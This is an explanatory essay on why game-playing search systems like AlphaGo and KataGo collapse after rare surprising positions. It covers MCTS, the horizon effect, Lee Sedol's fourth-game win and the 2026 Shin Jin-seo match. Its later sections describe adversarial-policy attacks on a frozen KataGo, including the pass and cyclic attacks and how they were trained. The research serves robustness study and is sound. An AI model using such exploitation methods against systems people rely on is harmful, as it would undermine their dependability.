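# Why strong search and learning systems degrade abruptly after rare surprising inputs

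## The parts of a planning system and what counts as a collapse

A planning system chooses an action by following the possible consequences of each option some way into the future and estimating how good each resulting situation is. In the strongest systems, a neural network makes these estimates after learning from an enormous amount of practice. Programs of this design play Go and chess far above human level, and learned estimates also guide self-driving cars and software agents.

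Such systems sometimes perform excellently for a long time, then reach a rare state that their estimates get wrong and act badly for many steps afterwards. AlphaGo's loss to the champion Lee Sedol in the fourth game of their 2016 match is the famous example. Engineers call the opposite behaviour graceful degradation, in which a disturbance reduces performance only in proportion to its size. Explaining the difference requires some vocabulary, much of which comes from Go.

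### The rules of Go that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, which is 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board, so a single move can remove even a group of forty stones.

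A group can become permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty points, because the opponent would have to fill both at once and the rules allow only one stone per turn. Go players call such a group alive. A dead group is still on the board but cannot escape capture against correct play, although removing it may take many moves.

Territory is empty space that one player's stones surround. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player with the larger total wins, after White receives some points as compensation for moving second. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs play under rules that score the board automatically, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

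Handicap stones even out a game of Go between unequal players by giving the weaker one several free moves at the start. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues gave four free moves to the opponents of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program. AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against the program Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A strong program can therefore start well behind and recover, so a bad position alone is not enough to explain a collapse.

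### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

A Go position offers roughly 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo made the problem manageable by stopping each line of play early, with an estimate in place of the rest of the game, and by concentrating on plausible moves. AlphaZero, the more general program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, gets both kinds of guidance from one neural network:

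$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The input $s$ is the position, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy prior, which gives each possible move a probability before any search. The output $v$ is the value estimate, which predicts the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then explores possible futures one at a time, growing a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each step of exploration, called a visit, goes as follows.

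1. Select: starting at the root, follow the highest-scoring move at each position until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: run the network on that position to get its value estimate and its policy prior.
4. Back up: return along the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on it and updating each move's average value. What is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

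The score in the selection step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $a$ is a candidate move, $Q(a)$ is the average value of all visits that have passed through it, $P(a)$ is its policy prior, $n(a)$ is the number of visits it has received, $N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has not yet tried much. It shrinks as a move collects visits, and $Q(a)$ gradually takes over. A move with a prior near zero earns almost no bonus and may wait a very long time for its first visit.

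When the visits run out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move, a choice less sensitive to outliers than taking the highest average.

Almost everything in this formula comes from the network, since $P$ is its direct output and $Q$ is an average of its value estimates. The rules supply a true result only where a line of play reaches the end of the game. The original AlphaGo had a partly independent check because it averaged the value estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end. AlphaZero dropped the playouts. Its dependence on the network also makes the method efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

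The network learns by self-play, in games against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random weights and knew only the rules. MCTS chose the moves for both sides, and each finished game gave a result $z$. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. In the second, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution over moves that the search produced, so the policy prior learns to predict what the search will prefer. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn produces better training games. AlphaZero went through 700,000 of these adjustments, each on 4,096 positions, and KataGo learned by much the same process.

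One design learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

### States outside the training and losses beyond the search

Distribution shift is a difference between the states a system trains on and the states it meets in use. Small shifts can occur within a single game of Go, because self-play produces the positions that copies of the program steer into. A legal position that neither copy would choose to enter may hardly appear in millions of games. Designers can widen the range of training states. KataGo's training varied the scoring rules and drew White's compensation at random around an average of 7 points, according to Wang and colleagues.

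Overfitting is a separate problem. AlphaGo's value network was first trained on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, and it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Its designers then generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The small gap is good evidence that the network handles new positions of the same sort, but little evidence of how it handles other sorts.

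The horizon effect is older and does not involve learning. It occurs when a search delays a loss beyond the depth it reaches and treats the loss as avoided. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traced unpredictable errors in chess programs to an interaction between the scoring of positions and the rules for stopping the search. Anything the scoring cannot detect when the search stops has no effect on the choice of move.

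Berliner's subsequent thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example. A pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, a pawn advance traps it. A search three half-moves deep detects this and finds an alternative, a pawn push that threatens a black knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search ends before it reaches the advance that traps the bishop. The program therefore scores the bishop as safe, although White has lost a pawn and will still lose the bishop. On the next turn, the program is likely to give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

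One remedy of the time extended the search's preferred line by two half-moves. That exposes a threat one move away but misses slower ones, so Berliner did not think shifting the horizon could solve the problem. MCTS has no fixed depth and follows promising lines much further than others, but every line still stops somewhere. Unless the game is over by then, the search relies on a value estimate for everything after that point. In Go, a dead group can take many moves to capture, so the loss may come long after the line stops.

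### Graceful degradation

The idea of graceful degradation comes from dependable computing, the engineering of computer systems that people can justifiably rely on. In *From Defects to Failures*, Parhami describes the field as an outgrowth of the "fault-tolerant computing" of the mid-1960s and places degradation one level short of failure. Parhami gives the example of a car with a weak joint in its brake piping. The joint breaks and fluid leaks out, unnoticed at first. The brakes are degraded once the pedal needs more force than usual, but they have failed only when the car does not stop in time.

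In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define an outage as the period during which a system delivers incorrect service, and restoration as the return to correct service. A system can also operate in a degraded mode, which offers some but not all of what the user needs.

Shelton and Koopman, in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, say a system degrades gracefully if it becomes gradually less useful as its parts fail. In a completely brittle system, any single failure makes the whole system fail. They apply this to an elevator in which a dispatcher normally sends the motor controller the next requested floor. If the dispatcher fails, the controller stops at every floor instead. Passengers wait longer, but the elevator keeps its essential functions of reaching every floor, working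 the doors and protecting the passengers.

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, formalized the idea by giving a program a family of specifications instead of just one. The more constraints hold, the stricter the specification the program must meet.

The concept fits learned systems imperfectly. In their elevator model, Shelton and Koopman assume that a failed component goes silent, so the rest of the system can detect the failure quickly. They explicitly exclude components that send well-formed but wrong information. A value network that rates a lost position as a win fails in this way, and because no signal is missing, nothing triggers a fallback.

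### The three stages of a collapse

A collapse is a fall in performance that is large and lasting compared with the event that triggered it. It has three stages, each measurable in principle.

The system begins by misjudging a state. Its value estimate, its policy prior or both are far from what a correct analysis would give.

The program then corrects its value estimate late. The delay is the number of steps between the damaging event and the estimate's move towards the truth. AlphaGo had two built-in reactions to signs of trouble. It searched longer when the most visited move was not the move with the highest average value, and it resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%. Both reactions depend on the program's own numbers, so an error that affects all of those numbers triggers neither.

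Last, the system recovers poorly, meaning that its later actions are worse than others still available to it. Recovery has to be judged against what is still attainable because captured stones do not come back. Similarly, Lin and colleagues say that software that cannot return to its original behaviour after a fault should reach an acceptable state and behave close to the original from there.

Real cases will not always fit these distinctions neatly. Berliner's chess programs made a new misjudgement on every move, so late detection is hard to distinguish from poor recovery. A system can also misjudge a state without harm, or detect a problem immediately and still handle it badly.

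A collapse differs from losing to a better player, where the position worsens gradually, the value estimate falls with it, and the losing player's moves stay about as good as they usually are. It also differs from random error. A search with some randomness may blunder once and choose correctly on a second try, whereas a blind spot, a class of states that the system consistently misjudges, produces the same mistake repeatedly. Slow decline, as when conditions drift over months away from those of the training, differs because there is no single event to recover from.

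Average scores can hide a collapse almost completely. Suppose two systems perform a task of 100 steps and normally score 100 on each step. In one run out of a thousand, the same fault hits both at step 51. System A drops to 80, then gains four points a step until it is back at 100. System B drops to 10 and stays there until the run ends.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the fault hits | 80 | 10 |
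| Average from the fault to the end of that run | 98.8 | 10 |
| Points lost in that run | 60 | 4,500 |
| Average over all 1,000 runs | 99.9994 | 99.955 |

System B loses 75 times as many points to the fault as System A, but their overall averages differ by less than 0.05 points. If B scored 0.05 points higher than A on ordinary steps, it would have the better average. An evaluator who watched 100 ordinary runs would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault.

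## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth game

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go. Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, from a position that commentators had considered nearly lost. AlphaGo misread one fight, still rated its chances as high for several more moves, and then played a series of bad moves that probably lost it the game.

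### From move 78 to the resignation

AlphaGo played Black, so its moves have odd numbers and Lee's have even ones. Lee began by taking secure territory in the corners and along the edges, which let AlphaGo build a large, loose framework across the top and centre. This was a gamble, because Lee would lose if the framework turned into territory. He began invading it at move 40. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere to keep the initiative, and it made no error when Lee probed for weaknesses from move 72 to move 76.

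Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a white stone placed directly between two black ones near the centre, and it threatened to cut them apart. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, had not foreseen it either and called it a "divine move".

AlphaGo replied at move 79 with a stone just below one of the pair. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called this the mistake on Twitter that day. He added that the value network's output was still around 70% in Black's favour at that point and fell sharply only at about move 87. Before then, Lee had played another strong move at 82. AlphaGo's moves at 83 and 85 were reasonable, but all four of its moves from 79 to 85 were based on an estimate that was probably much too high.

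AlphaGo played several very bad moves from move 87 to move 101. At move 97, for instance, it put a lone stone between two white ones in the lower-left corner, far from the fight, and Lee answered next to it. David Ormerod, who reviewed the game for the website Go Game Guru, considered the whole sequence typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make. AlphaGo played well again from move 131 to move 141, but too late to change the result, and it resigned after move 180.

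It is unclear when Black's position became lost. Go Game Guru's reviewers judged that Lee was ahead by move 92, and one of them, the professional An Younggil, identified Black's move 105 as the final losing move. If they were right, the game was still undecided when the estimate fell, and the weak moves that followed did more damage than move 79. The reviewers had no public program of AlphaGo's strength to check their analysis against, so the exact turning points are less certain than the order of events.

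Press reports say AlphaGo was set to resign in this match if its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, compared with 10% in the version that Silver, Huang and colleagues described. With that threshold, it could not have played another 93 moves after the drop at move 87 if its estimate had stayed near zero. Either the drop was smaller than it sounds or the estimate partly recovered.

In a 2019 interview with the South Korean news agency Yonhap, Lee said that move 78, his famous wedge, does not work if Black answers it properly, and he attributed the win to a bug in the program. On that view, the surprise alone did not lose AlphaGo the game, because the program had a good reply available and chose a different one.

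### One game in five

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, predicted before the match that it would beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that each member of the team had held up one finger for every game they expected AlphaGo to win.

The prediction came from testing, in which AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion in about one game in five. A delusion was a gap in its knowledge of the position that lasted for tens of moves. AlphaGo seemed to play far above any human level when it had no delusion, but Silver said the opposite was true when it had one.

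Suppose that each game has a 20% chance of containing a delusion, independently of the others, and that AlphaGo loses exactly those games. The chance of a 4–1 result is then

$$5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

A clean sweep has a chance of 33%, and two or more losses have a chance of 26%. So 4–1 was the most likely score, at 41%. The match result is weak evidence for the one-in-five figure, because a delusion rate of 5% would produce exactly one loss in 20% of such matches, and a rate of 40% would in 26%.

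The figure is a rounded number that Silver recalled in conversation years later, and he did not say who AlphaGo's opponents were in those tests. The choice of opponent matters because delusions arise in positions the program misjudges, and some opponents are better at creating those positions. Silver described Lee as having an amazing ability to probe for weaknesses. A copy of AlphaGo would presumably reach such positions less often because it tends to prefer the same moves.

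How long an error lasts is more informative than how often errors occur, because AlphaGo ran a new search at every turn. An error that lasts for tens of moves must come from something all of those searches share, such as the networks or the way the search divides its visits among moves, rather than from bad luck in one search.

AlphaGo's designers could not reliably tell when it was suffering from a delusion. During the fifth game, Silver and the team were convinced that it was suffering from another one, because it kept predicting a win in a position they thought was going badly wrong. AlphaGo won, and they accepted its evaluation only in the last few moves. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system that has exceeded their own judgement. The fourth game weakens the case for that advice, because AlphaGo had also predicted a win there and lost. A high estimate that puzzles strong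 human players can mean that the program has evaluated the position better than they have, or that it has missed something.

### Which part of AlphaGo failed at move 79

A common explanation is that AlphaGo gave move 78 a very low policy prior and therefore hardly searched it. This is plausible, because AlphaGo's policy network first learned from the games of strong amateurs on an internet server, where a move that surprised Gu Li would have been rare. But the low prior explains only why AlphaGo allowed the wedge. The search for move 79 started from the position after the wedge, so the prior of move 78 no longer mattered. A low prior could do harm in that search only if AlphaGo gave one to Black's correct reply or to one of White's best follow-ups.

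Ormerod suspected that the search was at fault. MCTS spends few visits on lines that look poor at first, so it can miss a narrow sequence in which every move is essential. The delay until move 87 fits this explanation well. Each move played brings the missed sequence closer to the root of the tree, until the search can hardly avoid it and the estimate drops suddenly.

The value network could also have been at fault. If it rated the positions at the end of White's best line as good for Black, the search would have scored that line as harmless even after finding it. The 70% that Hassabis reported was this network's output. The persistence of delusions also suggests a fault in the network, though the search could instead have missed the same kind of line on every turn.

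Anyone with the original networks could test these explanations against each other by playing out White's best line from move 79 and running the value network on each position without any search. If the network rated the later positions as bad for Black, the search had failed to reach those positions. If it still favoured Black deep into the line, the value estimate was wrong. They could also repeat the search at move 79 with many more visits to see whether the chosen move changed.

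DeepMind's David Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Lee played a sequence that AlphaGo "just hadn't predicted", and that the program was then unable to understand the position fully. He did not single out the policy prior, the search or the value network as the cause. Asked later about delusions in general, he traced them to several sources, among them the human games AlphaGo started from and the nature of the search. Accounts that blame the loss entirely on a low prior for move 78 therefore go further than Silver did.

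Fortune (2016) reported that Hassabis told reporters after the game that the loss was a valuable learning tool that would help identify weaknesses. DeepMind then increased the program's power, and the next version won all 60 of its games against strong human players. Silver credited additional self-play with removing delusions. The perfect record is good evidence that delusions had become much rarer. If they had still occurred in one in five games, and each had meant a loss, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been about one in 650,000. The record is not direct evidence about how the new version would have handled the position after move 78, since those games need not have included anything like it.

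### Why the play got worse after the estimate fell

By move 87, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had finally, and correctly, fallen, but its moves got worse. Silver said only that the program started to behave "rather oddly" once its evaluation fell. The usual explanation starts with AlphaGo's objective, which was to maximise its probability of winning.

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. When it was ahead, it therefore played slack-looking moves that gave away points without endangering the win. An Younggil suggested reading one such move in the second game as a declaration of victory. When a program is far behind, ignoring the margin weakens its play, because almost every line ends in a loss and the estimates for good and bad moves are all close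 to zero.

A small model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the true chance of winning depend on the expected lead in points, $m$, according to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/4}}$$

Suppose the program is choosing between a sound move, which preserves the expected lead, and a useless move that loses two points. Its estimate of each move's winning chance has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and it plays whichever move has the higher estimate.

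| | Level game | 16 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| True winning chance after the sound move | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| True winning chance after the useless move | 37.8% | 1.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| How often the program plays the useless move | under 0.001% | 40% |

The useless move loses the same two points in both columns, but in the second column the estimation noise is larger than the gap between the moves. Over eight turns, the number AlphaGo had from move 87 to move 101, a program with this much noise would make about three useless moves. Real positions offer many useless moves at once, which makes errors more likely. With ten useless moves available, the program would choose the sound move only about 15% of the time.

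The model slightly overstates the problem by keeping the noise constant. If the estimates came purely from playouts, the noise would also shrink as nearly all playouts began to end the same way. But the gap between the two moves shrinks faster, so the program would still need about 18 times as many playouts to tell them apart as reliably as in a level game.

A more serious doubt is that crowded estimates may explain only part of AlphaGo's bad play from move 87 to move 101, though they explain bad play in hopeless positions very well. AlphaGo did not resign for 93 moves after move 87, so its estimated chance of winning was presumably above 20% for much of that time. At 20%, the gap in this model is still 6.8 points, and the program would play the useless move less than 1% of the time.

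Another mechanism can operate before a position looks hopeless. In its search, a program assumes that the opponent will choose the replies it would choose itself. A human player who is behind often complicates the position and hopes for an error, but this kind of search gives a move no extra value for being difficult to answer.

The other involves forcing moves, which make a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it. A forcing move delays a coming loss by one move for each side, which can produce the horizon effect that Berliner saw in chess programs. The threat usually achieves nothing once the opponent answers, and it may use up an option that would have been valuable later. AlphaGo's crude playouts could have added to the problem, because playouts that sometimes leave an obvious threat unanswered overestimate how well it would work against Lee Sedol.

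Hassabis said that AlphaGo made a "bad mistake" early in the fifth game too, and reviewers thought that its moves from 48 to 58 gave Lee the lead. AlphaGo drew level by move 90 and won. According to Silver, its estimate had favoured a win throughout. The fourth and fifth games fit the idea that AlphaGo could recover from a mistake as long as its estimates still separated good moves from bad ones, but two games are too few to confirm it.

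### Making points count when a program is behind

Programmers knew about this weakness before 2016 because handicap games constantly exposed it. A program that gives a large handicap starts with a low chance of winning and may play carelessly from the first move. Petr Baudiš, who wrote the Go program Pachi, proposed a remedy in *Balancing MCTS by Dynamically Adjusting the Komi Value* (2011). Komi is the number of points White receives as compensation.

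Dynamic komi changes the score that the search counts as a win. A program that is 16 points behind might search as if it had 14 extra points, so that a loss by 10 counts as a win by 4. In the model above, this gives the sound move a 37.8% chance of "winning" and the useless move a 26.9% chance. The gap between them grows from 0.7 to 10.9 percentage points, which is large enough to detect despite the noise.

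The program has to withdraw the imaginary points as the game goes on, since only the real score decides the result. One of Baudiš's schemes for handicap games reduces them steadily with the move number. Another adjusts them during play to keep the estimated winning chance within a chosen range. If the program withdraws them too slowly, it may protect an imaginary lead when it should be taking risks, and lose the game.

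Dynamic komi is easy to apply with playouts, because each playout ends in a score and the program can add any number of points to it. A value network trained on games with only one komi can't be adjusted this way. KataGo is better suited to dynamic komi because its training games used different komi values.

KataGo also gives points a permanent place in its objective. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu, who created the program, defined the value of finishing a game with a lead of $x$ points as

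$$U(x) = \text{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rewards points, where $b$ is the width of the board, $c$ is a constant that sets how much points matter, and $x_0$ is the score that the network predicts for the current position. KataGo resets $x_0$ before each search. The curve is steepest at $x_0$, so gaining or losing a point matters most around the predicted score, even if that score is a heavy defeat.

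For the player who is 16 points behind, the two-point mistake reduces the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points, which lowers the first term by only 0.014 on its scale from −1 to +1. With $c$ set to 0.5 for illustration, the mistake also lowers the second term by about 0.033, so the total penalty is more than three times what it would be under the first term alone. In a level game, the same mistake lowers the first term by 0.245, so winning still dominates the choice of move when the result is in doubt.

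Both remedies apply only after the program's own estimate shows that it is behind. Neither would have corrected move 79, when AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 70%, or made that estimate fall sooner. They might have improved its moves from 87 onwards if it predicted the score accurately. That is a substantial condition, because a network that misjudges whether a group is alive will misjudge both the score and the winner.

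### KataGo against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the Go program KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with two handicap stones. According to a report on the second game in a Chinese newspaper, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course reviewing the match, describes these terms as an attempt to give the two sides roughly equal chances. In an interview with a Busan newspaper by 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, Shin said that games without a handicap are still too difficult for a human.

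羊城晚报 estimated that the two stones were worth about 17 points, while Live in the Future's commentary on the match, *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, put their value at 18 or slightly more. KataGo therefore began each game well behind. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reported that KataGo still won the first game, after an unexpected early move from which Shin never recovered. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

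None of these accounts describes a collapse, and the scores suggest there wasn't one. KataGo made up roughly 13 points of its initial deficit in the second game and 6 in the third. These figures are crude because a handicap's value depends on how the game develops, but a program playing aimlessly would have fallen further behind the world's best player. Midway through the second game, KataGo counterattacked so fiercely that Shin believed for a time that he was losing.

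Shin won by avoiding complications. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. In the Busan interview, Shin recalled being sure of victory before move 100, when the territories no longer seemed likely to change much.

Shin's criticism of KataGo was almost the opposite of the criticism of AlphaGo in 2016. Live in the Future quotes Shin telling The Korea Economic Daily that KataGo's weakness is that it is "too perfect", because it does not play unlikely gambits even when it is behind. An objective that rewards points would encourage this, since a gambit that usually fails usually loses points. So would a search that models the opponent as an equal, because such an opponent rarely falls for a gambit. Steady play keeps the margin small, but a player 10 points behind with few moves left needs the opponent to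 make a mistake, and steady play gives a careful opponent little opportunity to make one.

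## Opponents trained to defeat the Go program KataGo

AlphaGo's designers noticed its delusions while testing it. Later researchers tried to cause such failures deliberately. They froze a strong program, called the victim, and trained a second program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. This method can produce the same failure hundreds of times, so researchers can check what the victim predicted at every move.

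### Robots that lost to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner and the other victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. They could observe the victim's actions but not its network's weights, and they received a reward only at the end of each game.

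Freezing the victim makes the adversary's problem much easier. A victim that never changes is part of the adversary's environment, so ordinary trial-and-error learning can find behaviour that wins.

The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over untouched.

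To test whether seeing the adversary caused these falls, the researchers changed the runner's input so that it always showed the blocker in a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so it had been losing because of what it saw, not because the adversary physically blocked its way. Seeing the opponent did help the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78% when the runner was blinded.

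Odd behaviour alone was usually not enough to beat the victims. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all each won less than 1% of games as blockers and as sumo wrestlers, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Because a sumo wrestler loses by falling, the trained adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of cases while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents.

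These robots reacted directly to what they observed, without searching ahead. A program that searches ahead might have detected the danger in advance, so Go is a harder test for the attacker.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

Game theorists call the opponent that does best against a particular player its best response. A player's exploitability is what it loses by facing that opponent:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

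Here $\pi$ is the player's strategy, $b(\pi)$ is the best response to it, $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the player's average result against that response, and $v^*$ is the result when both sides play perfectly. Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent to approximate the best response. The opponent's results against the player give a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

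They also pointed out a weakness of the measure. By that measure, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The two programs differ in how much training an opponent needs to find a way to win.

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method for KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has the same access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

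The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also drew KataGo's simulated moves from KataGo's policy prior, instead of assuming that KataGo would reply as the adversary would. A plan that any sensible opponent would stop could therefore score well if KataGo was unlikely to stop it. The policy prior was an incomplete model of KataGo because it left out KataGo's search. Running that search in full at each of KataGo's simulated turns would have been more accurate, but it would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

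An adversary that loses every game gets little information about what works. Timbers and colleagues probably ran into this problem in chess. Their method beat an AlphaZero-style program trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more, and they suspected that the adversary never won often enough to learn. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem with a curriculum. Their adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a later one when it was winning more than half its games. After the adversary had caught up with the newest version, they had KataGo search as well, with more and more visits per move, up to 131,072.

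Training the strongest adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training took at least 15,900, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. It played about a million training games to KataGo's 57 million, and its network needed roughly a fiftieth as much computation per position. The adversary's limited training and poor general play are important evidence that it won by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo rather than by becoming better at Go.

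### The pass attack

An earlier adversary took only 0.13% as much compute to train as KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones across the large area that KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo also passed, which ended the game.

Under the computer rules used, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The automatic scoring removes stones only if they cannot possibly survive, so the adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board. KataGo therefore scored almost nothing for its area, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

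In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. It predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. It won only the three games in which it did not pass.

KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, so it failed at the game it was built to play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. However, a search of 32 visits was enough to resist the attack, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

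Timbers and colleagues had found something similar in Go. Their adversary waited until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and the automatic count gave the adversary the win. The AlphaZero-style victim predicted a win until the end. Its policy prior for passing was so low that its search hardly explored passing until late in the game, when its value network rated it as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate for passing to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but passing had already received so many visits that the program, which favours the most visited move, passed anyway.

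In a later version of that work, Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90% of games against KataGo without search and 65% when KataGo used 800 visits. They estimate that KataGo's strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo the rule against early passing and trained a new adversary. In an online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Adam Gleave recalled that the adversary made so little progress at one point that the team considered stopping. They continued training because they had spare processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

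The new attack works by capturing a ring of stones:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary gradually builds a larger ring around KataGo's. KataGo's stones now have enemies on both the inside and the outside.
3. The adversary fills the empty points next to KataGo's ring and captures every stone in it at once.

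KataGo usually has many chances to prevent this by capturing some of the stones around the ring or connecting the ring to a safe group. But it rates large rings as far safer than they are, so it plays elsewhere.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move, more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Its estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary's opening was poor. The adversary started the small inner group at move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. More than a hundred moves later, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. The adversary cut off the ring's last escape at move 189.

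When KataGo played with the rule against early passing, the adversary won all 1,048 test games against it without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against it with 4,096 visits. More search therefore lowered the adversary's win rate but did not remove the weakness. The rule had not created the weakness either, since the adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and no such rule.

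*Cyclic attack*, the researchers' online collection of game records, includes ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up one capture, and the result depends on whether that capture works.

### Amateurs, other programs and nine handicap stones

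The adversary that beats KataGo is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on an internet Go server, which ranked it as a novice. The results form a loop because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary because its search modeled human opponents as if they would reply like KataGo, but even its opening moves were weak.

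Without any further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both playing at a level where the best humans almost never win. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested both programs on positions with rings and found the same severe errors in judgement, as he wrote in a discussion headed *Go has been un-solved*. In a separate discussion, an experienced Go player who had watched the adversary gave a plausible explanation for its low win rates against these programs: it had memorised how KataGo tends to play. A different program may choose other moves and break up the trap by accident, even if its estimate of the position never reflects the danger.

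Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on an internet Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up.

He also beat that program after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine free moves would win almost every game against any opponent. Shin Jin-seo received only two stones from KataGo in their 2026 match and lost one of the three games.

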